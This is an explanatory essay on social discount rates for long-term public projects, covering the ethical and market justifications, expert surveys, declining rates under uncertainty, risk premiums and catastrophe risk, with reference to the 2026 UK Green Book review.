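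Saving is also an incomplete guide to how much people care about the future. A mother who saves for her children benefits other people who care about the next generation, but she has no reason to consider this benefit when deciding how much to save. In a numerical example by the economist Frikk Nesje, people also care about other families' descendants, which makes their full concern for the next generation 10–20% greater than their saving reflects. This lowers the appropriate discount rate by roughly 20–40%.

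### Four justifications for discounting

Revesz and Shahabian (2011), in *Climate Change and Future Generations*, attribute much of the confusion about discounting to people defending one reason for it while their opponents attack another. They distinguish four reasons: an ethical claim that later well-being matters less, the fact that people do discount the future, the expectation of economic growth, and opportunity cost. They conclude that none justifies the usual practice of discounting benefits to future generations at the rate of return in financial markets.

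Those who favour ethical judgement argue that living later doesn't make anyone matter less, and that people's choices about their own old age are a poor guide to what they should do for others.

Revesz and Shahabian object to discounting for growth partly because, as Fleurbaey and Zuber also argue, the people who benefit from climate policy may be poorer than the people who pay for it. They also object that treating the environment like ordinary consumption implies that rich generations care less about it than poor ones. These are good reasons to look at who benefits and to value environmental goods carefully, but there is still a case for discounting when the people who benefit will be richer than the people who pay.

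The opportunity-cost justification is harder to dismiss, because it doesn't depend on caring less about anyone.

### Is the project a poor gift?

Dexter Samida and David Weisbach made the opportunity-cost argument in 2007, and Weisbach returned to it with Eric Posner in their book *Climate Change Justice* (2010). How much to leave to future people is an ethical question, but whatever the amount, it makes sense to leave it in the form that does them the most good. Suppose a project costs £1 million today and brings benefits of £20 million in a hundred years, a return of about 3% a year. If the government put the £1 million into a fund earning 5%, people a century from now would have £131 million instead. Both options cost us the same, so the project is a poor way to help them.

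Someone who values future well-being exactly as much as our own should agree. At Stern's rate of 1.4%, the project's benefit is worth £5 million today, so the project passes easily. But the fund is worth £33 million at the same rate, so passing shows only that the project is better than doing nothing. At 5%, the benefit is worth £152,000 and the project fails, which is the right result if the fund is a real alternative.

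But rejecting the project does not create the fund, and even if the government sets one up, later governments have to leave it alone. Suppose there is a 2% chance each year that one of them spends it. The chance that it lasts a century is then about 13%, and the average payout falls to £17 million, which is less than the project would bring. Projects can fail too, for example if later governments stop maintaining a sea wall, but a fund is easier to divert to other uses.

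Defenders can reply that nobody needs to set up a special fund, because ordinary private investment also makes future people richer. If the government raises £1 million in tax, people would otherwise have invested some of that money and spent the rest. The reply is correct only for the part they would have invested.

Economists can allow for lost investment without discounting everything at 5%. Suppose an analyst discounts consumption at 2%, and a pound of private investment would have provided 5p of consumption every year forever. Losing that pound of investment is as bad as losing 5/2 = £2.50 of consumption, a figure known as the shadow price of capital. If a fifth of the project's cost comes out of investment and the rest out of consumption, the analyst counts the £1 million as

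£0.8 million + 0.2 × £2.5 million = £1.3 million

At 2%, the benefit of £20 million in a century is worth £2.8 million, so the project passes. This result depends on how much of the return people reinvest. If they reinvest a fifth of it, the shadow price rises to £4 and the cost to £1.6 million. As the share approaches two-fifths, the shadow price grows without limit, and the analyst is again comparing the project with a fund from which nobody withdraws money.

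Money may also be unable to make up for what future generations lose. Revesz and Shahabian object that people who use the opportunity-cost argument generally ignore irreversible damage, the rising cost of acting later, and whether other resources can replace what is lost. Suppose stopping a pollutant costs £1 million now, but cleaning it up in a century would cost £300 million. The fund's £131 million would not be enough, and any fund earning 5% will eventually be too small if the cost of repair rises faster than that. Defenders of the argument can answer that the analyst should then have valued the project's benefits more highly. That is fair if some sum of money would make up for the damage, but otherwise the fund cannot replace the project, however much it earns.

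### Which market rate?

The project in the example is a better use of the money than a fund only if the fund earns less than about 3% a year. £1 million grows to £868 million in a century at 7% a year, roughly the return analysts expect from UK shares after inflation. At 2%, close to the yield on inflation-linked government bonds, it grows to £7.2 million.

Shares earn more than bonds largely because they are riskier. Freeman and Groom warn against comparing a safe, long-term public project with a risky, short-term private one. If the project's benefits are reliable, it should be compared with the bonds, and it would leave future generations more than the bonds would.

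Taxes complicate the choice further. Suppose a company earns 5% on an investment and taxes take two-fifths of this, leaving savers with 3%. If the investment doesn't happen, society loses the whole 5%, because the government would have spent the tax on something useful. But savers were willing to postpone their consumption for 3%. So the pre-tax return better measures what displaced investment would have earned, while the after-tax return better measures time preference. Even the pre-tax return can overstate the benefit to society, because companies don't subtract the harm their pollution does.

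Government bonds avoid much of this difficulty but still do not provide a single rate. On 31 March 2026, inflation-adjusted yields on British bonds ranged from −0.48% for a maturity of two and a half years to 2.17% for 25 years. These yields are adjusted using the Retail Prices Index, while the Green Book uses a different measure of inflation. Official forecasters expect inflation in 2030 to be 2.3% on the Retail Prices Index and 1.9% on the Green Book's measure, so a bond yielding 2% after adjusting for the first would yield about 2.4% after adjusting for the second.

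The MIT economist Deborah Lucas defends market rates by arguing that outsiders can often check them, whereas a rate based on a model of welfare leaves important decisions to analysts with limited accountability. Anyone can look up a bond yield, but analysts still have to decide whether to base the rate on bonds, shares or company profits. Choosing 5% instead of 2% makes a benefit due in a century worth about an eighteenth as much today.

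### What experts recommend

For a study published in 2018, Moritz Drupp and colleagues asked more than 200 economists what risk-free discount rate a government should use for effects a century or more away. The answers ranged from 0% to 10%, with a median of 2% and a mean of about 2.3%. More than three-quarters of the economists found 2% acceptable. The researchers also asked how a government should split 100% of the weight between justice towards future generations and forecasts of average returns on financial assets.

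In 2023 Nesje and colleagues reported a smaller survey of philosophers who work on discounting. Freeman and Groom ran a survey in early 2026 for the British review. It was open to everyone, though they publicised it mainly to academics. It asked respondents to choose between social time preference and social opportunity cost.

| Survey | Pure time preference, δ | Ethics or markets? |
|---|---|---|
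| Economists, 2018 | Median 0.5%, mean 1.1% | Median weight on justice 70%, range 0–100% |
| Philosophers, 2023 | Median 0%, mean 0.9% | Median weight on justice 80%, mean 78.5% |
| UK review, 2026 | Median 0.5%, or 0.1% among invited experts | Of 109 people, 68% chose time preference, 10% opportunity cost, and 22% were unsure |

Most economists and philosophers would use both kinds of evidence, with more weight on ethics. In the British survey, six of the 14 invited experts chose time preference, two chose opportunity cost and six said they were unsure, possibly because the survey did not offer a mixture as an option. In its *Response to the UK Government review of discounting in the Green Book*, the research centre CETEx recommended keeping the time preference approach, setting δ to zero and applying a single, lower rate to all government projects.

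There is more agreement about the discount rate than about how to justify it. The British respondents' median for a risk-free ten-year project was also 2%, though only 33 to 41 people answered the questions about rates. When the philosophers chose δ and η as a pair for the DICE model, the median was 0.075% and 1.25, which gives 1.95% if growth is 1.5%. The economists in the 2018 survey mostly did not derive their answers from the Ramsey rule. Under that rule, their average values for δ, η and growth would give about 3.4%, more than a percentage point above the average rate they recommended.

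This agreement is useful to a government that needs a number, but experts on discounting are not a sample of the public. *Meta-emulation* (2025) makes this point about both earlier surveys, and more strongly about the philosophers'. It also shows that the remaining disagreement about δ affects the social cost of carbon, the present value of the damage from one more tonne of emissions. The median published estimate is lower than the experts' own values for δ would imply, by $21 per tonne of carbon for Drupp's sample and $56 for Nesje's.

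### Why the two approaches now give similar safe rates

For much of the 2010s and early 2020s, the market-based and welfare-based approaches gave very different discount rates in Britain. The Ramsey rule gave 2.5% before any allowance for catastrophes, while inflation-adjusted yields on government bonds were below zero. By June 2026 the gap had narrowed. Yields had risen to about 2% as the Bank of England's bond purchases and other unusual pressures on the market became less important, and Freeman and Groom had lowered the welfare-based rate to 1.875%, mainly through a new reduction for rare disasters.

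They argue that the two rates should be fairly close because investors are also citizens, and the return they will accept on a safe bond depends on their impatience, how much richer they expect to be, and how much they fear bad times. A large gap would also have strange consequences. Suppose that, with no inflation, a government bond pays £2 every six months for ten years and then repays £100. If investors require 5% a year, the bond sells for £92.21. A Treasury that discounts at 3.5% would value the same payments at £104.45, so it would appear to gain £12.24 on every bond it bought back. It would also appear to gain by nationalising private companies, because its discount rate was lower than theirs.

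Freeman and Groom therefore treat the market rate as imperfect evidence about the social time preference rate. If s is the welfare-based estimate and m is the market rate, corrected for its average bias, the best combined estimate is

w × s + (1 − w) × m

If the errors in the two estimates are unrelated, the weight on the welfare-based estimate is w = σ_m² / (σ_s² + σ_m²), where σ_s and σ_m are the typical sizes of the errors in the welfare-based and market estimates. If the market estimate's errors are typically twice as large, the welfare-based estimate gets 80% of the weight. Market evidence should get no weight only if the welfare-based estimate were perfect or the market rate contained no information.

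The formula is a good argument against ignoring markets altogether, but nobody knows how large the errors are, or how different market rates would be if people not yet born could trade. Someone who thinks this bias is large and very uncertain can accept the formula and still give market rates almost no weight.

The present agreement also depends partly on the judgement that the welfare-based rate should be reduced by half a percentage point for rare disasters. Without that reduction, it would be 2.375%. The two approaches differ more on how much to add for a project's risk. The agreement on safe rates may not last, because bond yields can change by several percentage points over a decade. Freeman and Groom want the Treasury to review its discount rate early if inflation-adjusted yields stay below zero for a sustained period, since this could mean that investors expect slower growth than the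 Treasury has assumed.

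## Why might the discount rate fall as the horizon lengthens?

Nobody knows what interest rates or economic growth will be over the next hundred years, so the right discount rate is uncertain too. If an analyst thinks it could be either 1% or 7%, using the average of 4% would understate what distant benefits are worth, because a benefit's present value at 4% is lower than the average of its present values at 1% and 7%. Averaging the present values instead is equivalent to using a discount rate that declines for more distant years.

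### Averaging present values

Suppose a project will pay $1,000 in 100 years. At 4%, compounded continuously, the payment is worth 1,000 × e^(−0.04 × 100), or $18.32, today. Now suppose the rate is equally likely to be 1% or 7% for the whole century. The payment is worth $367.88 at 1% and $0.91 at 7%, so its expected present value is $184.40, about ten times as much as at 4%. A single rate of 1.69% would give the same present value.

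Here is the same calculation for other dates:

| $1,000 paid in | At 1% | At 7% | Expected present value | Average rate from today | Forward rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | $990 | $932 | $961 | 4.0% | 3.9% |
| 10 years | $905 | $497 | $701 | 3.6% | 3.1% |
| 50 years | $607 | $30 | $318 | 2.3% | 1.3% |
| 100 years | $368 | $0.91 | $184 | 1.7% | 1.0% |
| 200 years | $135 | less than 1c | $68 | 1.3% | 1.0% |

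The forward rate is the rate between one future year and the next, here the year of the payment and the year after. It falls faster than the average rate, which still includes the higher rates of the early years.

In general, if each possible rate r₁, r₂ and so on has a probability p₁, p₂ and so on, the expected present value of a dollar in year t is

A(t) = p₁ × e^(−r₁t) + p₂ × e^(−r₂t) + …

and the average rate is −ln A(t) / t. The forward rate is an average of the possible rates, each weighted by its term in this sum. The terms with high rates shrink fastest, so the low rates gradually take over. After 100 years, the 1% case accounts for 99.8% of the expected present value. Replacing 7% with 20% would lower the $184.40 by only 46 cents, whereas replacing 1% with 2% would lower it to $68.

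Arrow, Cropper and colleagues (2014), in *Should Governments Use a Declining Discount Rate in Project Analysis?*, trace this argument to the economist Martin Weitzman, who concluded in 1998 that the far future should be discounted at the lowest possible rate. *Hyperbolic Discounting of the Far-Distant Future* (2017) proves a similar result for people who discount hyperbolically, meaning that their discount rate falls as the horizon lengthens even without uncertainty.

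Weitzman's conclusion is mathematically correct but awkward to apply, because people usually know least about the lowest possible rate. If an analyst adds a one-in-a-thousand chance that the rate is zero, that possibility accounts for half of the expected present value of a benefit about 620 years away, and the forward rate eventually approaches zero.

### Why the uncertainty has to last

The example assumes that whichever rate applies lasts the whole century. If a new coin toss chose between 1% and 7% each year, high and low years would mostly cancel out, and almost every century would average close to 4%. The expected present value of the $1,000 would then be $19.16 instead of $184.40, and the forward rate would stay just under 4% forever.

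Real interest rates persist to some degree, so one year of low rates tends to follow another. Even if rates always return to some long-run average, nobody knows exactly what that average is, and this uncertainty doesn't cancel out over time.

The decline also depends on how far apart the possible rates are. Freeman and Groom give an example in which the rate is permanently either 1% or 3%. The average rate starts at 2% and falls only to 1.76% after 50 years and 1.57% after 100.

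### Gollier's puzzle

In 2004 the economist Christian Gollier showed that similar reasoning can lead to the opposite conclusion. He considered what money invested today would be worth in the future, rather than what a future payment is worth today. In a century, $1 grows to $2.72 at 1% and to $1,097 at 7%. The average is about $550, which is equivalent to growth of 6.3% a year. To do better than this, a project that pays $1,000 in a century would have to cost less than $1.82, whereas averaging present values justified paying up to $184.40. As the horizon lengthens, Gollier's rate rises towards 7%, while Weitzman's falls towards 1%.

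Gollier and Weitzman (2009), in *How Should the Distant Future Be Discounted when Discount Rates are Uncertain?*, resolved the puzzle by taking account of how rich people will be in each case. In their model, society decides on a small project just before learning what capital will earn from then on. Once people know the return, they choose how much to consume and how much to invest. Let m₀ be the well-being that an extra dollar brings today, and m_t the well-being it brings in year t, after any discount for pure time preference. If people have planned well, they gain nothing by moving a dollar from consumption today to investment for year t, so whatever the return r turns out to be,

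m₀ = m_t × e^(rt)

A project that costs k today and pays b in year t is worthwhile if the expected value of m_t × b is at least the expected value of m₀ × k. Using the equation to replace m_t gives Weitzman's average of present values, weighted by m₀, while replacing m₀ gives Gollier's average of future values, weighted by m_t. Because both averages come from the same test, they give the same discount rate when weighted this way. Gollier and Weitzman show that this rate declines towards the lowest possible rate as the horizon lengthens.

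Weitzman's simple average is exactly right when η is 1, because people then consume the same amount today whatever return they expect, so m₀ is the same in both cases. By year 100, people in the 7% case are 403 times richer than people in the 1% case, so an extra dollar does them 1/403 as much good. With this weighting, the average future value of a dollar falls from $550 to $5.42. Dividing $1,000 by 5.42 gives $184.40 again.

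Gollier's original calculation was wrong because it valued a dollar the same in an enormously rich world as in a much poorer one. The solution assumes that the project pays the same amount in both worlds. If the project would pay more in the rich world, the analyst must also account for its risk.

### Uncertainty about growth

Economists can also derive a declining rate from the Ramsey rule, without using interest rates. Ordinary uncertainty about growth, like the risk of a disaster, is a reason to save more. Suppose someone is equally likely to consume £10,000 or £30,000 a year. If η is 1, an extra pound does them a third more good on average than if they were certain to consume £20,000. Economists call the resulting extra saving precautionary saving.

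If growth follows a bell curve, the average discount rate from today to year t becomes

R(t) = δ + ηg − η² × V(t) / (2t)

where V(t) is the variance of total growth between now and year t. If growth in one year says nothing about growth in the next, V(t) rises in proportion to t, so the reduction is the same at every horizon. It is also small. US consumption per person grew by 1.8% a year on average between 1889 and 1978, with a standard deviation of 3.6 percentage points. With an η of 2, this uncertainty lowers the discount rate by only 0.26 percentage points.

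If slow growth tends to persist, V(t) rises faster than t, and the reduction in the discount rate is larger at longer horizons. Arrow and colleagues report an example from Gollier in which long-run growth is equally likely to average 1% or 3%. With δ at zero and η at 2, the average discount rate falls from 3.8% today to 2% after 300 years. As in Weitzman's argument, the bad case dominates at long horizons, here because people would be poorer if growth were slow and would need the money more.

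The discount rate could also fall because people expect growth to slow. In the 2026 British survey, the median respondent would use a growth rate of 1.35% a year for the next ten years and 1% for the next hundred. With η at 1.25, this difference lowers the discount rate by about 0.4 percentage points.

### Evidence from US interest rates

The discount rate should fall faster when spells of low interest rates or slow growth last longer. In 2003 Richard Newell and William Pizer compared two models of interest rates, using yields on long-term US government bonds from 1798 to 1999. In one, rates follow a random walk, so a change in the rate has no tendency to reverse. In the other, rates gradually return to an average. Arrow and colleagues report that the forward rate falls from 4% to 2% in 100 years under the random walk, but takes 300 years to fall that far in the other model.

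The evidence favoured the random walk. When Newell and Pizer fitted the model with a stable average to nineteenth-century data, it predicted higher interest rates than the US had in the first half of the twentieth century. But this was a weak test, because two centuries of data contain very few long swings in interest rates.

In 2007 Ben Groom and colleagues used more flexible models and found that the forward rate fell faster at first than under the random walk, but levelled off at about 2%. Newell and Pizer had adjusted yields for inflation only from 1950 onwards, but a 2013 study that adjusted them more carefully still found that the rate declined. The decline therefore looks fairly secure, at least for bond yields, but its size depends on the model.

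### Evidence from economists' opinions

Weitzman used a different kind of evidence in 2001. He asked more than 2,000 economists what rate they would use for programmes to limit climate change. Their answers averaged 4%, with a standard deviation of three percentage points. He treated the answers as a probability distribution, fitted a gamma curve to them, and proposed these forward rates:

| Years from now | Forward rate |
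|---|---|
| 1–5 | 4% |
| 6–25 | 3% |
| 26–75 | 2% |
| 76–300 | 1% |
| After 300 | 0% |

To value a payment due in 100 years, an analyst applies each rate only to the years it covers. The rates average about 2% over the century, so $1,000 is worth $129 today. Applying the 1% rate to all 100 years would wrongly give $368.

The weakness of this method is that it treats disagreement between experts as uncertainty about the future. If the economists were making independent, unbiased forecasts of one true rate, their errors would largely cancel out. With 2,000 answers, the average would have a typical error of only 0.07 percentage points, and the discount rate would hardly decline at all. But economists use the same research and data, so they may share the same errors. Freeman and Groom found that suitable ways of combining forecasts make the rate decline much more slowly than in Weitzman's schedule.

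Many of the economists Weitzman surveyed were probably also giving ethical opinions, as he acknowledged. More data on growth or interest rates won't settle whether well-being matters less when it comes later. Other economists have shown that a society whose members differ in patience can have reason to use a declining rate, but their argument is about sharing resources between people with different preferences, not about the probability that one person's ethical view is true.

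Weitzman's schedule also depends on treating the discount rate as a single uncertain number. *The Weitzman Premium on the Social Cost of Carbon* (2025) instead treats δ and η as separately uncertain, each with its own gamma curve, and finds that the discount rate generally falls more slowly.

### Evidence from British consumption

When Britain adopted a declining schedule in 2003, it relied on Newell and Pizer's results for American bonds. For the 2026 review, Freeman and Groom used British consumption per person from 1830 to 2025. With their recommended values of δ and η, they estimated the average discount rate under several models of future growth:

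| How growth behaves in the model | 1 year | 75 years | 125 years | 300 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each year is independent | 2.70% | 2.70% | 2.70% | 2.70% |
| Some of each year's shock carries over to the next | 2.73% | 2.71% | 2.71% | 2.71% |
| Permanent average unknown, estimated from the past 50 years | 2.58% | 2.01% | 1.76% | 1.30% |
| One of the distinct growth periods since 1831 becomes permanent | 1.91% | 1.61% | 1.47% | 1.27% |
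| One of the 16-year blocks since 1831 becomes permanent | 1.91% | 1.43% | 1.23% | 0.90% |

The discount rate falls substantially with the horizon only if nobody knows whether fast or slow growth will become permanent. Ordinary booms and recessions are so short that they cause almost no decline. The rate is also nearly the same at all horizons in models where the economy switches between temporary periods of fast and slow growth. Adding rare disasters lowers the rate by nearly the same amount at every horizon.

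That uncertainty seems real. British growth was much faster in the late twentieth century than it has been since, and it's hard to say which period is the better guide to the next hundred years. But analysts have to assume that a past period will become permanent, because they cannot establish this from the data, and some versions of the assumption give absurd results. In one model, the collapse of 2020 was classified as a separate state of the economy. Treating that state as a possible permanent future made long-run discount rates implausibly negative, so Freeman and Groom left this version out of their main results.

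The model based on the past 50 years also assumes that permanent average growth cannot be below zero. This is a sensible way to keep the estimates within bounds, but the lowest possible discount rate eventually dominates, so ruling out permanent decline partly determines the rate for the distant future.

Several of the models suggest that the forward rate should fall by about 0.5 to 0.75 percentage points over the first century. Freeman and Groom recommended cutting the rate by half a percentage point after 30 years and by another quarter of a point after 75. Their recommendation is a compromise between models and can't be derived directly from the data, but it is still better evidence for British policy than the behaviour of American bonds.

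### Do governments end up reversing their own plans?

Critics object that a declining rate leads governments to make plans they will later want to cancel. Today's government applies a low rate to the years between 2076 and 2126. In 2076, those years will be the near future, and the government may then apply a higher rate to them. Economists call a plan time-inconsistent if people would reverse it merely because time has passed.

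The objection is right about one kind of declining rate. Suppose a government sets δ at 0.5% for the first 30 years and zero afterwards, because it thinks people may discount their own well-being but not that of later generations. Adding 2% for growing wealth gives a discount rate of 2.5% for 30 years and 2% after that. Freeman and Groom compare two projects that cost the same, one paying £100 in 40 years and the other £125 in 50 years. Today the later payment is worth more, at £39.58 against £38.67. In 30 years' time, a government using the same rule will discount both payments at 2.5%, which makes the earlier one worth more, at about £78 against £76. The later generation that the zero rate was meant to benefit would therefore have chosen the project that pays earlier.

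A rate that declines because of uncertainty doesn't have this problem, as long as δ is constant and governments take account of what they learn. In the example where the rate is permanently either 1% or 7%, suppose a government can commit itself now to spending $400 in year 50 on a project that will pay $1,000 in year 100. The expected present value of the benefit is $184 and that of the cost is $127, so the project passes. If people have learned by year 50 that the rate is 1%, the $1,000 will be worth $607 then, and the project should go ahead. If they have learned that the rate is 7%, it will be worth only $30, and they should cancel. Today's government would agree with both decisions, so it would do better to leave the choice open until year 50 than to commit itself now.

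A problem arises if the government in year 50 restarts the old schedule from its first rate. It would then value $1,000 due 50 years later at $318 and cancel the project, even if it had learned nothing about the rate. Newell and Pizer propose updating the schedule regularly as new data arrive. This works in principle, but governments have been slow to do it. Britain kept its 2003 schedule for more than two decades. Freeman and Groom recommend reviews every five years, which would help if each review used the data on growth and interest rates since the last one.

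### Small errors over long periods

Declining rates make distant benefits count for more, but they don't make estimates of those benefits reliable. Suppose an analyst uses a constant rate of 3% when the true rate is slightly lower. Here is how far the analyst will undervalue a benefit:

| True rate | Due in 20 years | 100 years | 200 years | 400 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.9% | 2% | 9% | 18% | 32% |
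| 2.8% | 4% | 18% | 32% | 54% |
| 2.7% | 6% | 25% | 44% | 69% |

No method of estimating the discount rate is accurate to a tenth of a percentage point, and the choice of model matters even more. Using the British estimates, £1 million due in 30 years is worth £446,000 today if growth in each year is independent. If growth in one of the 16-year blocks becomes permanent, it is worth £602,000, about a third more. For £1 million due in 300 years, the two values are about £310 and £67,000. Part of this gap comes from the models' different starting rates, and most of the rest comes from how quickly the rate declines.

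The British series covers only 195 years of growth, so a model of growth over 300 years cannot be tested against even one complete example, and more data will not change that soon. Freeman and Groom therefore recommend no discount rates for horizons beyond 125 years, and think even that may be too long for some projects.

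## How should a project's risk affect its long-term value?

The case for a declining discount rate applies to benefits that are certain, and few public projects have certain benefits. Nobody knows how many drivers will use a new road in 2060, or whether a vaccine factory will ever have to run at full capacity. Analysts deal with most of this uncertainty by estimating an average, or expected, benefit. The discount rate should reflect only systematic risk, the part of a project's risk that moves with the wealth of society as a whole.

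### Two projects with the same expected benefit

Suppose a toll road and a pandemic defence each have an expected benefit of £100 million in 20 years. There is a 90% chance that people will then consume 40% more than they do today, and a 10% chance that a disaster will leave them consuming 30% less. The road provides the most benefit in good times, when people travel more, while the pandemic defence provides the most in bad times.

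If η is 1.25, an extra pound does 1.4^(−1.25) = 0.66 times as much good as it does today if people are richer, and 0.7^(−1.25) = 1.56 times as much if they are poorer. Leaving out pure time preference, the road is worth

0.9 × £110m × 0.66 + 0.1 × £10m × 1.56 ≈ £67m

Here is the same calculation for the pandemic defence and for a project without risk:

| | Benefit in good times | Benefit in a disaster | Expected benefit | Value today | Implied discount rate |
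|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toll road | £110m | £10m | £100m | £67m | 2.1% |
| Safe project | £100m | £100m | £100m | £75m | 1.5% |
| Pandemic defence | £50m | £550m | £100m | £115m | −0.7% |

The defence has the least predictable benefits of the three but is still worth the most, because over half of its expected benefit arrives when people need it badly. An analyst can get the same values by adjusting the benefits for risk instead of the discount rate. The road's uncertain £100 million is worth as much as a certain £89 million, and the defence's uncertain £100 million is worth as much as a certain £155 million. The analyst then discounts these certain amounts at 1.5%.

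Many risks are unrelated to national wealth. A contractor may sue, costs may overrun, or a new technology may make the project obsolete. Freeman and Groom want analysts to include these risks in their estimates of costs and benefits. Raising the discount rate instead would reduce the value of later benefits more than earlier ones, even if both were equally likely to fall short.

### From beta to a discount rate

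Economists measure systematic risk by a project's beta. Measured against consumption, beta is roughly the percentage by which a project's benefits rise when society's consumption is 1% higher. It is negative if the benefits rise when society gets poorer. The project's discount rate is

risk-free rate + beta × price of risk

where the price of risk is the extra yearly return that society requires for each unit of beta.

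The welfare and market approaches give very different risk premiums. Freeman and Groom consider a project with an expected benefit of £100 million in ten years and a 95% chance of a benefit between £50 million and £150 million. If η is 1, ordinary variation in British growth would justify adding at most 0.22 percentage points to the discount rate, even if the benefit were perfectly correlated with the economy.

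Investors in British shares expect to earn about 5 to 5.5 percentage points a year more than from safe bonds. The reviewers reduce this premium to 4 to 4.5 points for society, partly because some of it compensates investors for taxes and trading costs. They estimate that an average public project has a beta of 0.4 to 0.5, which gives it a premium of about 1.9 points.

The evidence for that beta is indirect because it comes mainly from private companies in sectors such as health, education and utilities. A hospital company's profits may follow the economy much more closely than its patients' health does. Estimates for particular sectors can also be far from the average. Gollier and colleagues estimated a beta above 2 for railways, but the economists they surveyed would typically add only one percentage point to the safe rate for a railway.

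Rare disasters account for part of the gap between the two approaches. In the reviewers' example of a 2% chance of a ten-year slump, the risk-free discount rate is 2.26%. Suppose two projects each have an expected benefit of £100 million in normal times, but in the slump one would lose £200 million and the other would gain £500 million. The discount rate is then 3.0% for the first and 1.65% for the second. Without the disaster, the risk premium would be only 0.1 percentage points.

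Lasting uncertainty about growth also raises the premium. Suppose growth is equally likely to be 4.8% or −0.8% a year for a century, and that a project's benefits grow by 2.3% a year in the first case and shrink by 0.38% in the second. With δ at 0.5% and η at 1, the average discount rate for a safe benefit falls from about 2.5% to 0.4% over the century, but the project's rate stays close to 2.4%. The uncertainty is therefore little reason to lower the project's rate. Freeman and Groom nevertheless recommend the same premium at every horizon. A constant premium is easier to apply, but it may overvalue the distant benefits of projects that depend on growth.

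### The Arrow-Lind theorem

In 1970 Kenneth Arrow and Robert Lind argued that governments can ignore the risk of individual projects because they spread it over so many people. Their theorem has three conditions:

- The government receives all the benefits and pays all the costs, then passes the net result on to people through taxes.
- The result is unrelated to what people's incomes would be without the project.
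- Each person's share of the result shrinks towards zero as the population grows.

If a country has 70 million people who each consume £30,000 a year, and a project's result typically varies by £100 million in either direction, each person's share of that variation is £1.43. The cost to each person of bearing a small risk is about ½ × η × share² / consumption. If η is 1.25, this comes to about 0.004p per person, or £3,000 for the whole country. Because each person's cost is proportional to the square of their share, spreading the risk over twice as many people halves the total cost.

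Now suppose the second condition fails because the project does well when people consume 10% more than expected and badly when they consume 10% less. The extra cost is about η × share × 10%, or 18p per person and £12.5 million in total. Sharing the risk among more people doesn't reduce this total, because the project's losses come when everyone is already poorer than expected.

Freeman and Groom reject the theorem as a guide to policy because they think this second condition usually fails. Their estimated betas suggest that public benefits tend to rise and fall with the economy. Deborah Lucas makes the same objection. The first condition also fails for many long-term projects. If a sea wall breaks in 2120, the families behind it will bear most of the loss unless the government compensates them.

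### A lower rate for social insurance

The estimated risk premium was about half a percentage point in the reviewers' welfare model, which included disasters, about one point in their survey, and 1.9 points in market data. Freeman and Groom recommended a premium of 1% for standard projects and −0.5% for social insurance projects, which bring their largest benefits when society is in severe decline. With a safe rate of 2%, the discount rate starts at 3% for standard projects and 1.5% for social insurance. Both rates then decline over time. On these schedules, £1 million due in a century is worth about £78,000 today if it comes from a standard project and £339,000 if it comes from social insurance.

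Their examples of social insurance are pandemic preparedness and measures against the largest terrorist attacks. Departments would need the Treasury's permission to use the lower rate, since they would otherwise be tempted to claim it for ordinary projects. IFoA's *Shaping the future under uncertainty* (2026), a post by a group of British actuaries, also lists flood defences. Many flood defences do not fit the definition of social insurance. A flood can ruin a town without making the country noticeably poorer, and a richer country has more property for a barrier to protect, so the barrier's beta may be positive. The flooded families' need is a reason to give their losses more weight, but not to use a lower discount rate.

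A premium of −0.5% is also a rough average. Freeman and Groom calculate that a project whose benefits are 80% larger in a disaster should have a premium of about −0.3%, based on evidence from British slumps since 1831. The premium should be about −0.7% under a more severe assumption, based on international evidence, that there is a 1.7% chance each year of losing 29% of consumption. The benefits of the pandemic defence in the table are eleven times as large in a disaster as in good times, and its premium is −2.2%. For a project like that, analysts would do better to value the benefits separately in each scenario.

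In the reviewers' survey, 11 of the 12 experts who answered thought the premium should vary by project, but only 3 of the 12 government respondents agreed. Norway allowed different premiums from 1999 but stopped in 2014, partly because the adjustments were opaque and inconsistent across sectors. A single premium avoids these problems, but Christian Gollier estimated in 2026 that using one discount rate for everything is as bad as permanently losing 15–45% of consumption. Even if the true loss is a small fraction of that, it would be worth estimating betas for the largest projects.

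### When nobody is left to benefit

If humanity has a chance p of dying out each year, people will be alive in year t with probability (1 − p)^t. Expected total well-being is then

u(c₀) + (1 − p) × u(c₁) + (1 − p)² × u(c₂) + …

These weights are almost the same as those from a pure time preference rate of p, so someone can use Nicholas Stern's 0.1% and still believe that people in 2126 matter as much as people alive today.

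How the risk of catastrophe affects the discount rate depends on the kind of catastrophe. The astronomer Martin Rees gave civilisation no better than a fifty-fifty chance of getting through this century without a serious setback. If every such setback meant extinction, this risk would add about 0.7 percentage points to the discount rate. If the setbacks left poorer survivors, the risk would be a reason to lower the rate.

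When a policy changes the risk of extinction, analysts need to use different discount rates with and without the policy. If a programme permanently halves the yearly chance of extinction from 0.1% to 0.05%, humanity can expect to last 2,000 years on average instead of 1,000. An analyst should therefore discount at 0.05% with the programme and 0.1% without it. An analyst who uses 0.1% in both cases is assuming that survival is equally likely in both, and so will find no benefit from the extra survival. The value of the extra thousand years depends on whether lives that would otherwise never occur count as a benefit.

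### Weitzman's dismal theorem

In 2009 Martin Weitzman showed that the possibility of a catastrophe that leaves survivors with almost nothing can make the expected value of an extra pound infinite. He called this result the dismal theorem. With a constant η, the value of an extra pound rises without limit as consumption approaches zero. Its expected value stays finite only if the probability of extreme losses falls fast enough, as the losses get larger, to offset this rise.

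A simplified version shows how this works. Suppose that, if a disaster happens, the chance that less than a fraction φ of consumption survives is φ^α. A lower α makes extreme losses more likely. The average value of an extra pound after the disaster, compared with a pound before it, is α / (α − η) if α is greater than η, and infinite otherwise. With η at 1.25, this gives:

| α | Chance that a disaster destroys over 99% of consumption | Average value of an extra £1 |
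|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1 in 10 billion | £1.33 |
| 2 | 1 in 10,000 | £2.67 |
| 1.3 | 1 in 400 | £26 |
| 1.25 | 1 in 320 | Infinite |

Freeman and Groom fit a similar curve to the five years since 1831 in which British consumption per person fell by more than 5%, and get an α of about 16.5. But the average loss in those years was about 10%, so the data provide almost no evidence about losses of 99%.

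Weitzman argued that the same problem arises with climate change. Scientists have limited evidence about how strongly the climate responds to carbon dioxide, and they must also estimate how uncertain they are. The probabilities of extreme losses can therefore fall even more slowly than those in the table. He thought the results of a cost-benefit analysis could depend mainly on judgements about extreme outcomes, which analysts often leave out. He did not conclude that society should spend everything it has on cutting emissions.

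William Nordhaus replied that the theorem holds only if extreme losses are likely enough and extra consumption becomes infinitely valuable as consumption approaches zero. The second assumption implies that society should make enormous sacrifices to remove even a tiny chance of losing everything, but people don't treat remote risks such as asteroids that way. When he tested pessimistic assumptions in his DICE model, catastrophe occurred only when the climate was very sensitive, damage rose steeply and governments failed to respond.

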